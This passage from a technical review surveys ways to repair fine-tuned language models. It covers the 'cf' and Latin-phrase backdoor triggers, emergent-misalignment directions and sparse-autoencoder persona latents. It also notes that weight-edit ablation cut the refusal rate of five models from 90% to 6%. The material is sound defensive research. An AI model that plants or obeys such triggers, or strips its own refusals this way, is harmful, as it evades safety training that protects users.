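After the harmful fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues train a new LoRA addition for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. They call this recovery, but no weight returns to its earlier value. A router compares each prompt's activations in the highest-scoring layer with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the addition on if they are closer to the harmful ones. All other prompts go to the unrepaired model.

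On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 20% harmful data, SLDR lowered the average harmful score from 11.5 to 0.08, while accuracy on SST2 stayed at 92%. Antidote reached 1.5 in the same experiment but reduced accuracy to 85%. The strongest alternative was BDS, which gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning and reached 1.7 with 92% accuracy. On Mistral-7B, SLDR lowered the score from 49.4 to 0.1. On a Llama model whose weights had all been fine-tuned, the score was 1.1 with SLDR and 47.7 with BDS.

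The choice of layers explains little of this success, most of which seems to come from training on 100 safe answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained other layers instead, the harmful score was 0.2 rather than 0.1 on Mistral-7B and 0.9 rather than 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The high accuracy depends on the router. With the addition switched on for every prompt, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.4% on SST2 and from 84.3% to 72.7% on AG News. The router avoids this loss by keeping task prompts away from the repair. In one test it separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but those are easy to tell apart. Disguised requests are harder. Translating harmful requests into Zulu gave a harmful score of 61.5 with SLDR and 66.8 without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also write prompts that the router misclassifies as harmless.

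### Replacing the output of five attention heads

These experiments all concern lost refusals, but Haseeb and Tahir (2026) applied a similar idea to emergent misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, using rank-32 LoRA. For each of the three resulting models, they computed a direction from the average difference between the activations for misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts.

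They then looked for the attention heads that push activations along this direction. They took the output of one head in the fine-tuned model, inserted it into the original model, and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned towards the direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five for each organism. Three heads appeared in all three lists.

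To repair an organism, they replaced the output of its five chosen heads at every token with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each matching the chosen set in the number of heads per layer. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

| Organism | No replacement | Ten random sets, average | Five chosen heads | Chosen minus random, with 95% interval |
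|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 33.5 | 22.9 | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Finance | 50.7 | 55.3 | 12.5 | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Sports | 41.7 | 42.6 | 11.1 | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

Restoring the chosen heads worked better than restoring any of the ten random sets in every organism. The number of coherent answers, out of 144, also rose from 109 to 115 for the medical organism, from 118 to 132 for finance and from 113 to 132 for sports. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate fell from 51% to 29% for medical, from 62% to 14% for finance and from 53% to 12% for sports. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, especially for finance and sports. But the random sets were not matched for how much fine-tuning had changed the heads, so part of the advantage may come from undoing a larger change.

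The test is also small. The 144 answers are 16 samples for each of nine prompts, taken from a set of prompts that the medical organism had answered in both aligned and misaligned ways. On a broader set of 168 prompts, the unrepaired organisms were misaligned less often, 27% to 35% of the time. A check for collateral damage used 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the score changed by at most one question. Such a check would reveal a badly broken model but not a moderate loss of ability.

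The replacement also leaves the weights unchanged. The original model has to run alongside the fine-tuned one on the same text to supply its heads' outputs for every new token, which roughly doubles the computation. Restoring the weights of the five heads wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. A head's output depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so an output taken from the original model also reflects all of that model's earlier layers. Haseeb and Tahir point out that their method therefore doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible for the misalignment.

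Restoring the original outputs may not be necessary. In a separate check on ten prompts, setting the outputs of the chosen heads to zero also reduced each organism's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. The check used fixed answers, though, and did not test whether the models wrote fewer misaligned answers of their own.

### Removing hidden triggers

Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, so ordinary safety tests are likely to miss it. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by poisoning 100 of 1,000 training examples. A made-up Latin phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful ones, and rewriting a news text as poetry made it assign the wrong topic to the text.

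Their method learns an on-off switch for each neuron. Each switch has a trainable number z, and the neuron's output is set to zero unless sigmoid(z) is above 0.5. The method trains the switches on 100 examples, using a loss that is low when the model answers ordinary prompts as before, it answers prompts containing the trigger as though the trigger were absent, and few neurons are switched off. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the sigmoid instead.

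The method switches off neurons and copies nothing back from the old checkpoint, so it is a form of pruning, but it prunes far less than Antidote. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the refusal trigger from 100% to 0%. Switching off 0.13% reduced the rate for the "cf" trigger from 90.6% to 5.5%, and switching off 0.14% reduced the rate for the poetry trigger from 100% to 15.2%. The poetry trigger still worked 30.1% of the time on news from a different source. On three tests of general ability, neither model lost more than 3.3 points.

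A variant without the gradient substitution shows why such tests are needed. It also disabled the refusal trigger, but only because it broke the model, whose score on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to zero.

A more serious limitation is that Yu and colleagues use the trigger itself to train the switches. A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and one who does could simply filter it out of prompts. The experiments show that a few neurons are enough to disable a known backdoor in these two models, but not how to find an unknown one.

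### When the old checkpoint is at hand

A full rollback to the old checkpoint also discards what the model learned from fine-tuning. In the SLDR experiments, fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score on SST2 from 70.6% to 92.4%.

The simplest compromise is to blend the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Restoring a random share of the delta parameters does nearly the same thing on average, so IRR's advantage over random restoration suggests that its selection would also beat blending. NLSR and SLDR provide weaker evidence for restoration itself, because NLSR gains more from going beyond the old weights than from restoring them, and SLDR trains new ones.

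*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights, with no training and no intervention while the model runs. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) moves a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model back towards the original in steps. By the third step, the model's losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with the original's, compared with only 0.46 on ordinary instructions. This is roughly what a selective repair should do, since it restores the original behaviour on harmful requests while leaving the model different elsewhere.

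Restoring lost refusals may not require the checkpoint, though. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples were enough to restore safe behaviour after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, with little change in general ability. A fixed prefix, with no change to the weights, reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another that had received less safety training. Since such small interventions can bring refusals back, fine-tuning on harmless data probably leaves most of the original safety training in place, and a careful search for the damaged weights may be unnecessary.

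Those results do not cover emergent misalignment. The five-head replacement is the closest equivalent here that does, but it only works while the original model is also running. Anyone who can run both models could instead send the user's task to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the original.

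## Removing a direction from the activations

Direction ablation takes much less compute than Haseeb and Tahir's head replacement because it doesn't require running a second model. It only requires computing one vector once and doing a small subtraction at each token. It can also remove harmful changes from the residual stream even if no one knows which heads or neurons caused them.

### Finding the direction

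Researchers usually find the direction by a difference of means. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, run one set of prompts that brings out a behaviour and another that does not. They record the activation h at the last token of the user's turn and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

r = v / ‖v‖

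This gives one unit vector r per layer. For emergent misalignment, the two sets usually contain misaligned and aligned answers instead of prompts. Averaging cancels out what is specific to a single answer but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, so if the misaligned answers also tend to be shorter or blunter, r will partly encode that too.

The method is simple but fairly stable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction separately from each half of its data, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82. With ridge regularisation, a more elaborate method, the similarity was only 0.29.

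### Ablation and steering compared

The dot product r·h measures how far an activation extends along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

If the activation is h = (3, 1) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along r is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The component along r is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Steering instead adds the same multiple of r to every activation. *MidSteer* (2026) describes a third operation, reflection, which subtracts twice as much as ablation and so reverses the sign of the component along r.

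| Operation | Resulting activation | Component along r |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Ablation | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Steering by −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 |
| Steering by −4 | (0.6, −2.2) | −1.4 |
| Reflection | (−0.12, −3.16) | −2.6 |

Steering by −2.6 would match ablation here, but only for this activation. At a token where h = (1, 0), the component is 0.6. Ablation again brings it to zero, while steering by −2 pushes it to −1.4. No single steering strength suits every token, so steering tends to remove too little at some and too much at others. Ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

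Zero isn't always a neutral value for the component along r. If ordinary, harmless text averages 0.5 along r, ablation shifts its activations away from the values the later layers normally receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, write nonsense. The remedy is to set the component to a reference average instead of zero. With a reference of 0.5, the activation in the example becomes (1.74, −0.68).

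### Writing the projection into the weights

Ablation doesn't have to run as a separate step. Everything in the residual stream comes from a few kinds of matrices, typically the token embedding, the attention output and the last matrix of each block of neurons. If such a matrix W receives the input z, it adds Wz to the stream. Projecting r out of that addition gives

Wz − r(rᵀWz) = (W − rrᵀW)z

so replacing W with W − rrᵀW has the same effect at no extra cost while the model runs. Each column of W is itself a vector in the residual stream, and the edit treats it exactly as ablation treated (3, 1). Multiplying rrᵀW by a number between 0 and 1 removes only part of the component. Steering can't be written into W in this way, because it adds the same vector whatever z is. That would take a separate bias term.

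Editing the weights is equivalent to ablating the activations only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Ablating the activations at layer 20 removes everything the earlier layers have written along r, while editing layer 20's weights removes only what that layer adds along r.

Glass and colleagues used the weight edit to remove refusals from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. An attacker can therefore use the same operation to make a safe model harmful. The example also shows why ablation is better at fixing emergent misalignment than at restoring lost refusals. Ablation only removes things from a model, and a model that has stopped refusing usually needs something added.

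### More than one direction

A behaviour may occupy several directions. Subtracting the projection onto each of them separately works only if they are at right angles, because otherwise it removes their overlap more than once. Suppose the second direction is (1, 0). The two directions span the whole plane, so removing both should leave (0, 0), but separate subtraction gives (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) − (3, 0) = (−1.56, −1.08). The correct formula stacks the directions as the rows of a matrix V and projects onto their span:

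h′ = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺Vh

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which corrects for the overlap and also copes with redundant directions.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, used this formula to ablate up to five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ablating one direction was enough to suppress the refusals that safety training had produced. When a system prompt told the model to refuse everything, even five directions didn't capture the whole behaviour, and in the Qwen model, removing three or more began to make the answers incoherent. Three different ways of computing the direction gave distinct vectors that controlled safety refusals about equally well.

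### Halving misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested ablation on emergent misalignment. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice and computed r from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers. They then sampled 800 answers per condition to the eight questions from the Betley paper. Their misalignment rate counts all answers, including incoherent ones.

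Ablating r only in the band of layers where it had the most effect lowered the rate from 21.4% to 9.8% and left coherence about the same. Ablating it at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent, so part of the further drop may come from damage to the model.

Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. This is a weak control, and matching the random direction's norm, as Drake and Eberstadt did, doesn't strengthen it because a projection doesn't depend on the norm. Ablating the direction from a model misaligned by insecure code, a stronger control, did not remove the misalignment either. The drop to 9.8% therefore depends on ablating the right direction rather than just any meaningful one.

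The failure of the insecure-code direction makes sense because the two directions have little in common. Their cosine similarity was 0.27 after correcting for the directions in which all the model's activations vary most. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code training with other random seeds, the resulting directions had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. A defender may therefore have to compute a new direction for each harmful dataset, which requires a sample of misaligned answers from the damaged model. Drake and Eberstadt had 38 to 177 such answers per dataset.

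All of the ablation results come from a single training run. With 800 answers per condition, sampling noise can't explain a fall of 11.6 points, but a model from another run might depend on its direction more strongly or more weakly.

### Transplanting the direction

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for a model to misbehave. To test whether it is sufficient, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and added it to the activations of another model that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning. Over three training seeds, the transplanted directions produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a larger test with 2,000 answers per condition, the rate of misaligned answers was 3.55% with the transplanted direction, 0.90% with a random direction and 0.55% with no intervention. A sentiment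 direction, tested with 800 answers, produced a rate of 0.38%.

These rates are low, but so were the rates for the models that supplied the directions. After LoRA training on insecure code, the instruction-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers only 3.4% of the time. The transplant reproduced much of this weak effect, and the misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. A fourth seed was excluded because its model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to compute a direction.

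The medical direction was less effective. Adding it to the original base model raised misalignment only modestly, and the effect differed clearly from the controls only at the highest strength. Ablating the direction also left about half the misalignment in place, so the medical model's misalignment seems to depend on more than this one vector.

### Why another experiment removed almost everything

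Soligo and colleagues came much closer to complete removal with ablation in 2025. They took the difference-of-means direction at layer 24 of a model organism and ablated it at every layer, which cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Nadaf (2026) summarises these experiments in an appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The following table compares the results with those of Drake and Eberstadt.

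| Model | Layers ablated | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank organism | Layer 24 only | 17% | 4% | 76% |
| Low-rank organism | All | 17% | 0.25% | 99% |
| Fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | Most effective band | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
| Fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | All | 21.4% | 3.1% | 86% |

Much of the gap between the two main results, 0.25% and 9.8%, comes from which layers are ablated. Later layers can write the harmful component back after ablation removes it at an earlier one, so ablating at every layer should remove more. The fair comparison is between 99% and 86%, and the 86% includes some loss of coherence.

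The fine-tuning method probably explains part of what is left. A low-rank addition may have to rely on a direction that affects many behaviours, whereas full fine-tuning can spread the change out. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the medical model's weight change to lower ranks and found that misalignment returned steadily as they restored more ranks, which suggests that no small part of the change produces all of the misalignment.

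Their experiments with insecure code also support this. As the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, and full fine-tuning on the same data produced almost none. The lower the rank, the more closely the change in activations followed the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly in the opposite direction. The near-total removal may therefore depend heavily on using low-rank model organisms.

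The source of the direction also matters. Soligo and colleagues derived it by comparing the misaligned organism with the model it came from, whereas Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned answers. Nadaf's own ablation used directions taken from the model before any harmful fine-tuning and removed only 36% of the misalignment in a low-rank organism, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee a clean removal.

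Soligo and colleagues also had more success with directions taken from another model. According to Nadaf, their direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in organisms trained on other data and with other low-rank set-ups. Those organisms all started from the same released model, and their directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. The insecure-code and medical directions that Drake and Eberstadt compared were much less similar, and one came from LoRA and the other from full fine-tuning. A direction from one model may work on another when both became misaligned in nearly the same way.

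In an appendix, Soligo and colleagues also report ablating the direction from weights. Projecting it out of the organism's LoRA addition alone reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The addition's output had little component along the direction (cosine 0.04), and later layers apparently turned that output into the harmful component. Editing only the weights that fine-tuning changed can therefore miss most of the harm, even when ablating the same direction from the activations removes nearly all of it.

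### Steering away during training made things worse

Steering a model away from the misalignment direction during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of this direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Over three training runs, misalignment averaged 49.7% with steering and 24.2% without it, and the increase was at least 23 points in each run. Steering along random directions of the same length did not raise misalignment, which ranged from 15.5% to 19.4%.

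Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the bad medical answers are easiest to produce when the component along r is 2.6. If steering subtracts 4 on every pass, training can raise the component to 6.6 so that it is still 2.6 after the subtraction. Once the steering stops, the component is 6.6 instead of 2.6.

Ablation deletes whatever training adds along r, so training cannot change the model's behavior through that direction. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction while training a 32B model on insecure code with LoRA, then tested the model without ablation. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% when nothing was ablated during training and 4.4% when a random direction was ablated. The model still learned to write insecure code at nearly the usual rate.

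They attribute the opposite outcomes to the data. They think the direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it forces the model to learn the narrow task another way. For medical advice, they think the direction is part of a more distributed solution. Nadaf instead attributes the outcomes to the operation, since ablation did reduce misalignment in the 32B medical model. But that model was larger and had already been fine-tuned, so the size and timing differ too. Ablating the direction while fully fine-tuning the 7B model on bad medical advice would help settle the question.

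The result is a reason for caution about prevention and is not evidence against repairing a finished model. Steering a finished model can overshoot, as in the worked example, but the weights cannot compensate because no training follows.

### Placing the edit where it does less damage

The incoherent answers after all-layer ablation show that removing a direction can disturb other behaviour. A variant of the weight edit is meant to reduce this disturbance by changing the activations in a different place. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) developed it to change the values that two open Qwen models express on politically sensitive topics, and they describe it in *Thomson*, a report by the information company Thomson Reuters and its partners.

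An edit can remove the component along r without moving the activation straight back along r. Chen and colleagues write the change to a matrix W as

ΔW = b(rᵀW), with r·b = −λ

where λ is the share of the component to remove. Ordinary ablation uses b = −λr. Any other b with the same dot product removes just as much along r, but also changes the activation at right angles to it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) forbids such sideways changes and proves that b must then lie along r. Chen and colleagues allow them, and use the freedom to avoid the coordinates that matter most to the model's other answers.

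They measure how much each coordinate matters with the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(next token) / ∂zᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is one coordinate of the matrix's output, and the average runs over text covering safety, tool use, several languages and general ability. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in that coordinate noticeably changes the model's predictions. The edit divides each coordinate of r by its sensitivity, then rescales the result so that it still removes the chosen share:

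gᵢ = rᵢ / (Fᵢ + 0.05F̄)

b = −λg / (r·g)

F̄ is the average sensitivity. Adding 5% of it stops the edit from piling almost everything onto coordinates with a sensitivity near zero.

In the earlier example, h = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). If the second coordinate is eight times as sensitive as the first, then, ignoring the small added term, g is (0.6, 0.1) and r·g is 0.44. Full removal now subtracts about (3.55, 0.59) instead of (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (−0.55, 0.41), which again has no component along r. The activation moves 3.6 units instead of the 2.6 under ordinary ablation, but mostly in the less sensitive coordinate. When each squared change is weighted by its coordinate's sensitivity, the predicted disruption falls from 37 to 15. If all coordinates were equally sensitive, the formula would reduce to ordinary ablation.

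Chen and colleagues ran an automated search of 201 trials for each method, varying the direction, location and strength of the edit. They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the edited model's predictions match the original's and grows as they diverge. At the same misalignment rate, their method's KL divergence was 51% to 80% lower than that of ordinary ablation.

Only part of that advantage may come from the Fisher information. Their search minimised the divergence over several tokens on a broad set of prompts, which is also how they scored the comparison. The search for ordinary ablation minimised the divergence at a single token on a narrower set. They recalculated its scores on the broader measure but did not repeat the search, so ordinary ablation might have done better if its search had also used that measure.

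The misalignment rate is also defined differently here, as the share of value-probing prompts on which the model fails to respond in line with the desired value. The experiments involved no harmful fine-tuning, so they don't test the method on emergent misalignment, but it would apply in the same way because it needs only a direction and a set of ordinary texts.

After the edit, Chen and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so their results reflect the combined effect of the edit and the training. The resulting models scored about 75 points higher than the originals on a 100-point test of answers to contested geopolitical questions. Average accuracy on 18 general benchmarks changed by no more than a point, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by 0.8 points.

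## Turning down misaligned-persona latents found with sparse autoencoders

A direction computed from two averages can mix malice with anything else that separates the two sets of answers, such as their length. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a finer set of directions. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction, and researchers can often tell what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. To repair a model, they look for latents that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and turn those down.

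### Zeroing a latent and steering against it

In the notation of *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, an SAE turns an activation h into a list of numbers z and back again:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The first line gives each latent j a value zⱼ, and the function σ sets nearly all of these values to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining latent's direction by its value and adds up the results. The direction of latent j, dⱼ, is row j of W_dec. Training adjusts both matrices to bring ĥ as close to h as possible using only a few active latents. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 were active at any one token.

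Zeroing latent j removes exactly its contribution, so h becomes h − zⱼdⱼ. Steering adds αdⱼ at every token, with a negative α to turn the latent down. In the earlier example, h = (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along this direction is 2.6, but the latent's value may be only 1.5, because other SAE latents account for the rest. At another token, h = (1, 0) and the latent is inactive.

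| Operation | Latent active, h = (3, 1) | Latent inactive, h = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the latent | (2.1, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| Ablating its direction | (1.44, −1.08) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Steering by −2 | (1.8, −0.6) | (−0.2, −1.6) |

Zeroing changes the least of these operations, since it affects only tokens where the latent is active. Steering affects every token, but it can also turn a latent up, which zeroing cannot. Nearly all the repairs described below used steering. The exception is *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, who zeroed latents.

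### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using only pre-training text. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. For each latent, they averaged its value over the tokens and measured how much that average rose after fine-tuning. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously bad advice, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases as candidates.

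A latent can become more active without causing misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards each candidate, using a push 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each. They then scored each latent at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect.

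Limiting incoherent answers to 10% for each latent makes the comparison fairer than using the same strength for all of them. The limit is still loose for a repair, because few users would accept one incoherent answer in ten.

Each latent's number is its rank by increase in activity. Of the ten latents, number 10 had the strongest effect in causing misalignment, and the others ranged from 31 to 573. The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to a latent's effect. Nobody tested latents ranked outside the top 1,000, and some of those may well be useful.

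Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by an estimate of their effect instead. For a latent with direction d, they compute

attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on a given answer. Suppose the activation extends 3 units further along d than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on a misaligned answer by 0.2. The attribution is then 0.6, the estimated rise in loss if the activation along d returned to its average. A latent that is 8 units above average but has no effect on the loss has an attribution of zero.

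They computed this for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the difference within each pair. Ranking latents by this measure, rather than by increase in activity, put more latents in the top 100 that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and the average effect of the top 100 was larger. The method also needs only the misaligned model, so it still works if the earlier checkpoint is lost.

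### Toxic and sarcastic personas

Wang and colleagues call latent 10 the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation separated such prompts from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they steered GPT-4o towards this latent, the model answered like a comically evil character.

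Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm. Latent 89 activates on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, latent 31 on satire and reported sarcasm, and latent 55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates.

These latents offer an explanation for emergent misalignment. The model learns many characters during pre-training, and a narrow dataset of bad advice is easier to fit if an unpleasant one becomes more active. That character then affects answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones, so training on bad advice can reduce the loss just by making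 this latent more active.

Steering against the ten latents suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, again with incoherence held to 10%. Wang and colleagues describe the latents as working robustly across several misaligned models. However, they used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, select them and measure the result, so the reductions may be smaller on new prompts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) avoided this problem by keeping separate prompts for the final test of *BLOCK-EM*, a method that penalises such latents during training.

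### Turning up what fine-tuning turned down

The most precise figure for GPT-4o comes from turning latents up instead of down. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most after training on bad advice. Many of the latents that could correct the misaligned models relate to answering questions or giving advice. Turning up the latent whose activity had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. It also kept incoherence below 1%, whereas turning up any of the other effective latents made answers less coherent.

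OpenAI calls this latent the "assistant persona". It is the most active latent on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering towards it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering against it makes them abstract and whimsical.

Many of the latents that worked best for repairing a model did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when OpenAI steered against them. OpenAI therefore distinguishes latents that drive misalignment from latents that protect against it. Turning up a protective latent may counteract the toxic persona without removing it. It could also make a model fine-tuned to write satire or fiction produce blander writing, and neither the misalignment score nor the incoherence score would show that loss.

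Building the SAE takes a lot of compute, since the one for GPT-4o was trained on 136 billion tokens of text. Retraining the model on a few hundred harmless examples also realigned it, and this requires no SAE.

### Zeroing ten latents in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen looked for similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents, mostly on pre-training text and chats. They compared the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models just before the answer begins, and listed the 200 latents whose directions best matched the difference.

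They picked ten latents by hand from each list, using automatic descriptions and a steering test on 32 multiple-choice questions as guides. One Llama latent is most active on prompts that ask the model to play an evil character, and another on accounts of psychological manipulation. Qwen has one for sarcasm and one for fictional villains.

Zeroing the ten latents at one layer substantially reduced misalignment, and the models remained coherent. Some misalignment remained, which is unsurprising because each latent covers little of the change. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with the difference between the two models, so it accounts for about 2% of the difference's squared length. Later layers could also restore some of the harm, as they do after a direction is ablated at one layer.

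The selection was fairly stable. Arditi repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared every time, including all ten chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 appeared every time, but these included only five of the chosen ten.

Many of the chosen latents also became more active after training on good medical advice, though the increase was usually smaller. A rise in activity therefore does not by itself show that a latent is involved in the harmful behavior.

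### A replication on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with that problem by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field. Changes that come only from learning about medicine, for example, should then cancel out. They used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had released for Llama and Qwen, and added two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned all four models with LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

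For each field they listed the 200 latents that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, then chose about 30 candidates per model by hand. Testing every latent would have been too slow, because testing one at a single strength took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and up to five hours on Gemma 3.

Turning up latents that fine-tuning had suppressed greatly reduced misalignment in the medical models. In Llama, turning up a latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%, or from 55 of 240 answers to 4. A latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.50% to 1.25% in Gemma 2, and a latent for warnings about safety and consent reduced it from 20.74% to 2.50% in Qwen. In most cases the effect carried over to the other fields.

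They also steered against latents that could cause misalignment. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after steering. The third column gives the highest rate of misaligned answers that each latent produced in a well-behaved model.

| Model | Latent turned down | Highest rate induced | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 22.9 → 2.9 | 23.8 → 2.1 | 27.1 → 8.3 |
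| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4 | 25.4 → 4.2 | 21.3 → 5.0 | 26.7 → 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 25.4 → 4.2 | 21.3 → 17.9 | 26.7 → 14.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9 | 27.5 → 0.4 | 16.7 → 0.4 | 18.8 → 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 27.5 → 11.7 | 16.7 → 14.6 | 18.8 → 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonization briefing | 4.4 | 35.0 → 4.2 | 25.4 → 8.8 | 27.1 → 7.1 |
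| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 35.0 → 5.4 | 25.4 → 16.3 | 27.1 → 6.3 |

Arditi and Chen had also picked the latents for propagandistic praise in Llama and sarcastic praise in Qwen. This agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different training data and selected latents differently, although they used the same SAEs.

The figures make steering look somewhat more effective than it is, because each is the lowest rate over several steering strengths, chosen on the same eight questions used to calculate it. The limit on incoherence was also less strict than in the GPT-4o experiments. If a model already gave more than 10% incoherent answers, Vetter and colleagues accepted runs with a rate of incoherence close to its starting level. For example, the Llama security model went from 17.9% to 22.9% incoherent answers.

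The data also contain two slips. The medical Qwen model starts at 25.4% in these results but 20.7% elsewhere in the paper. All six numbers for another Llama latent match those for a Gemma 2 latent, so one set is probably a copying error. Neither affects the main drops for Llama and Gemma 2.

### Random latents and the missing half of the test

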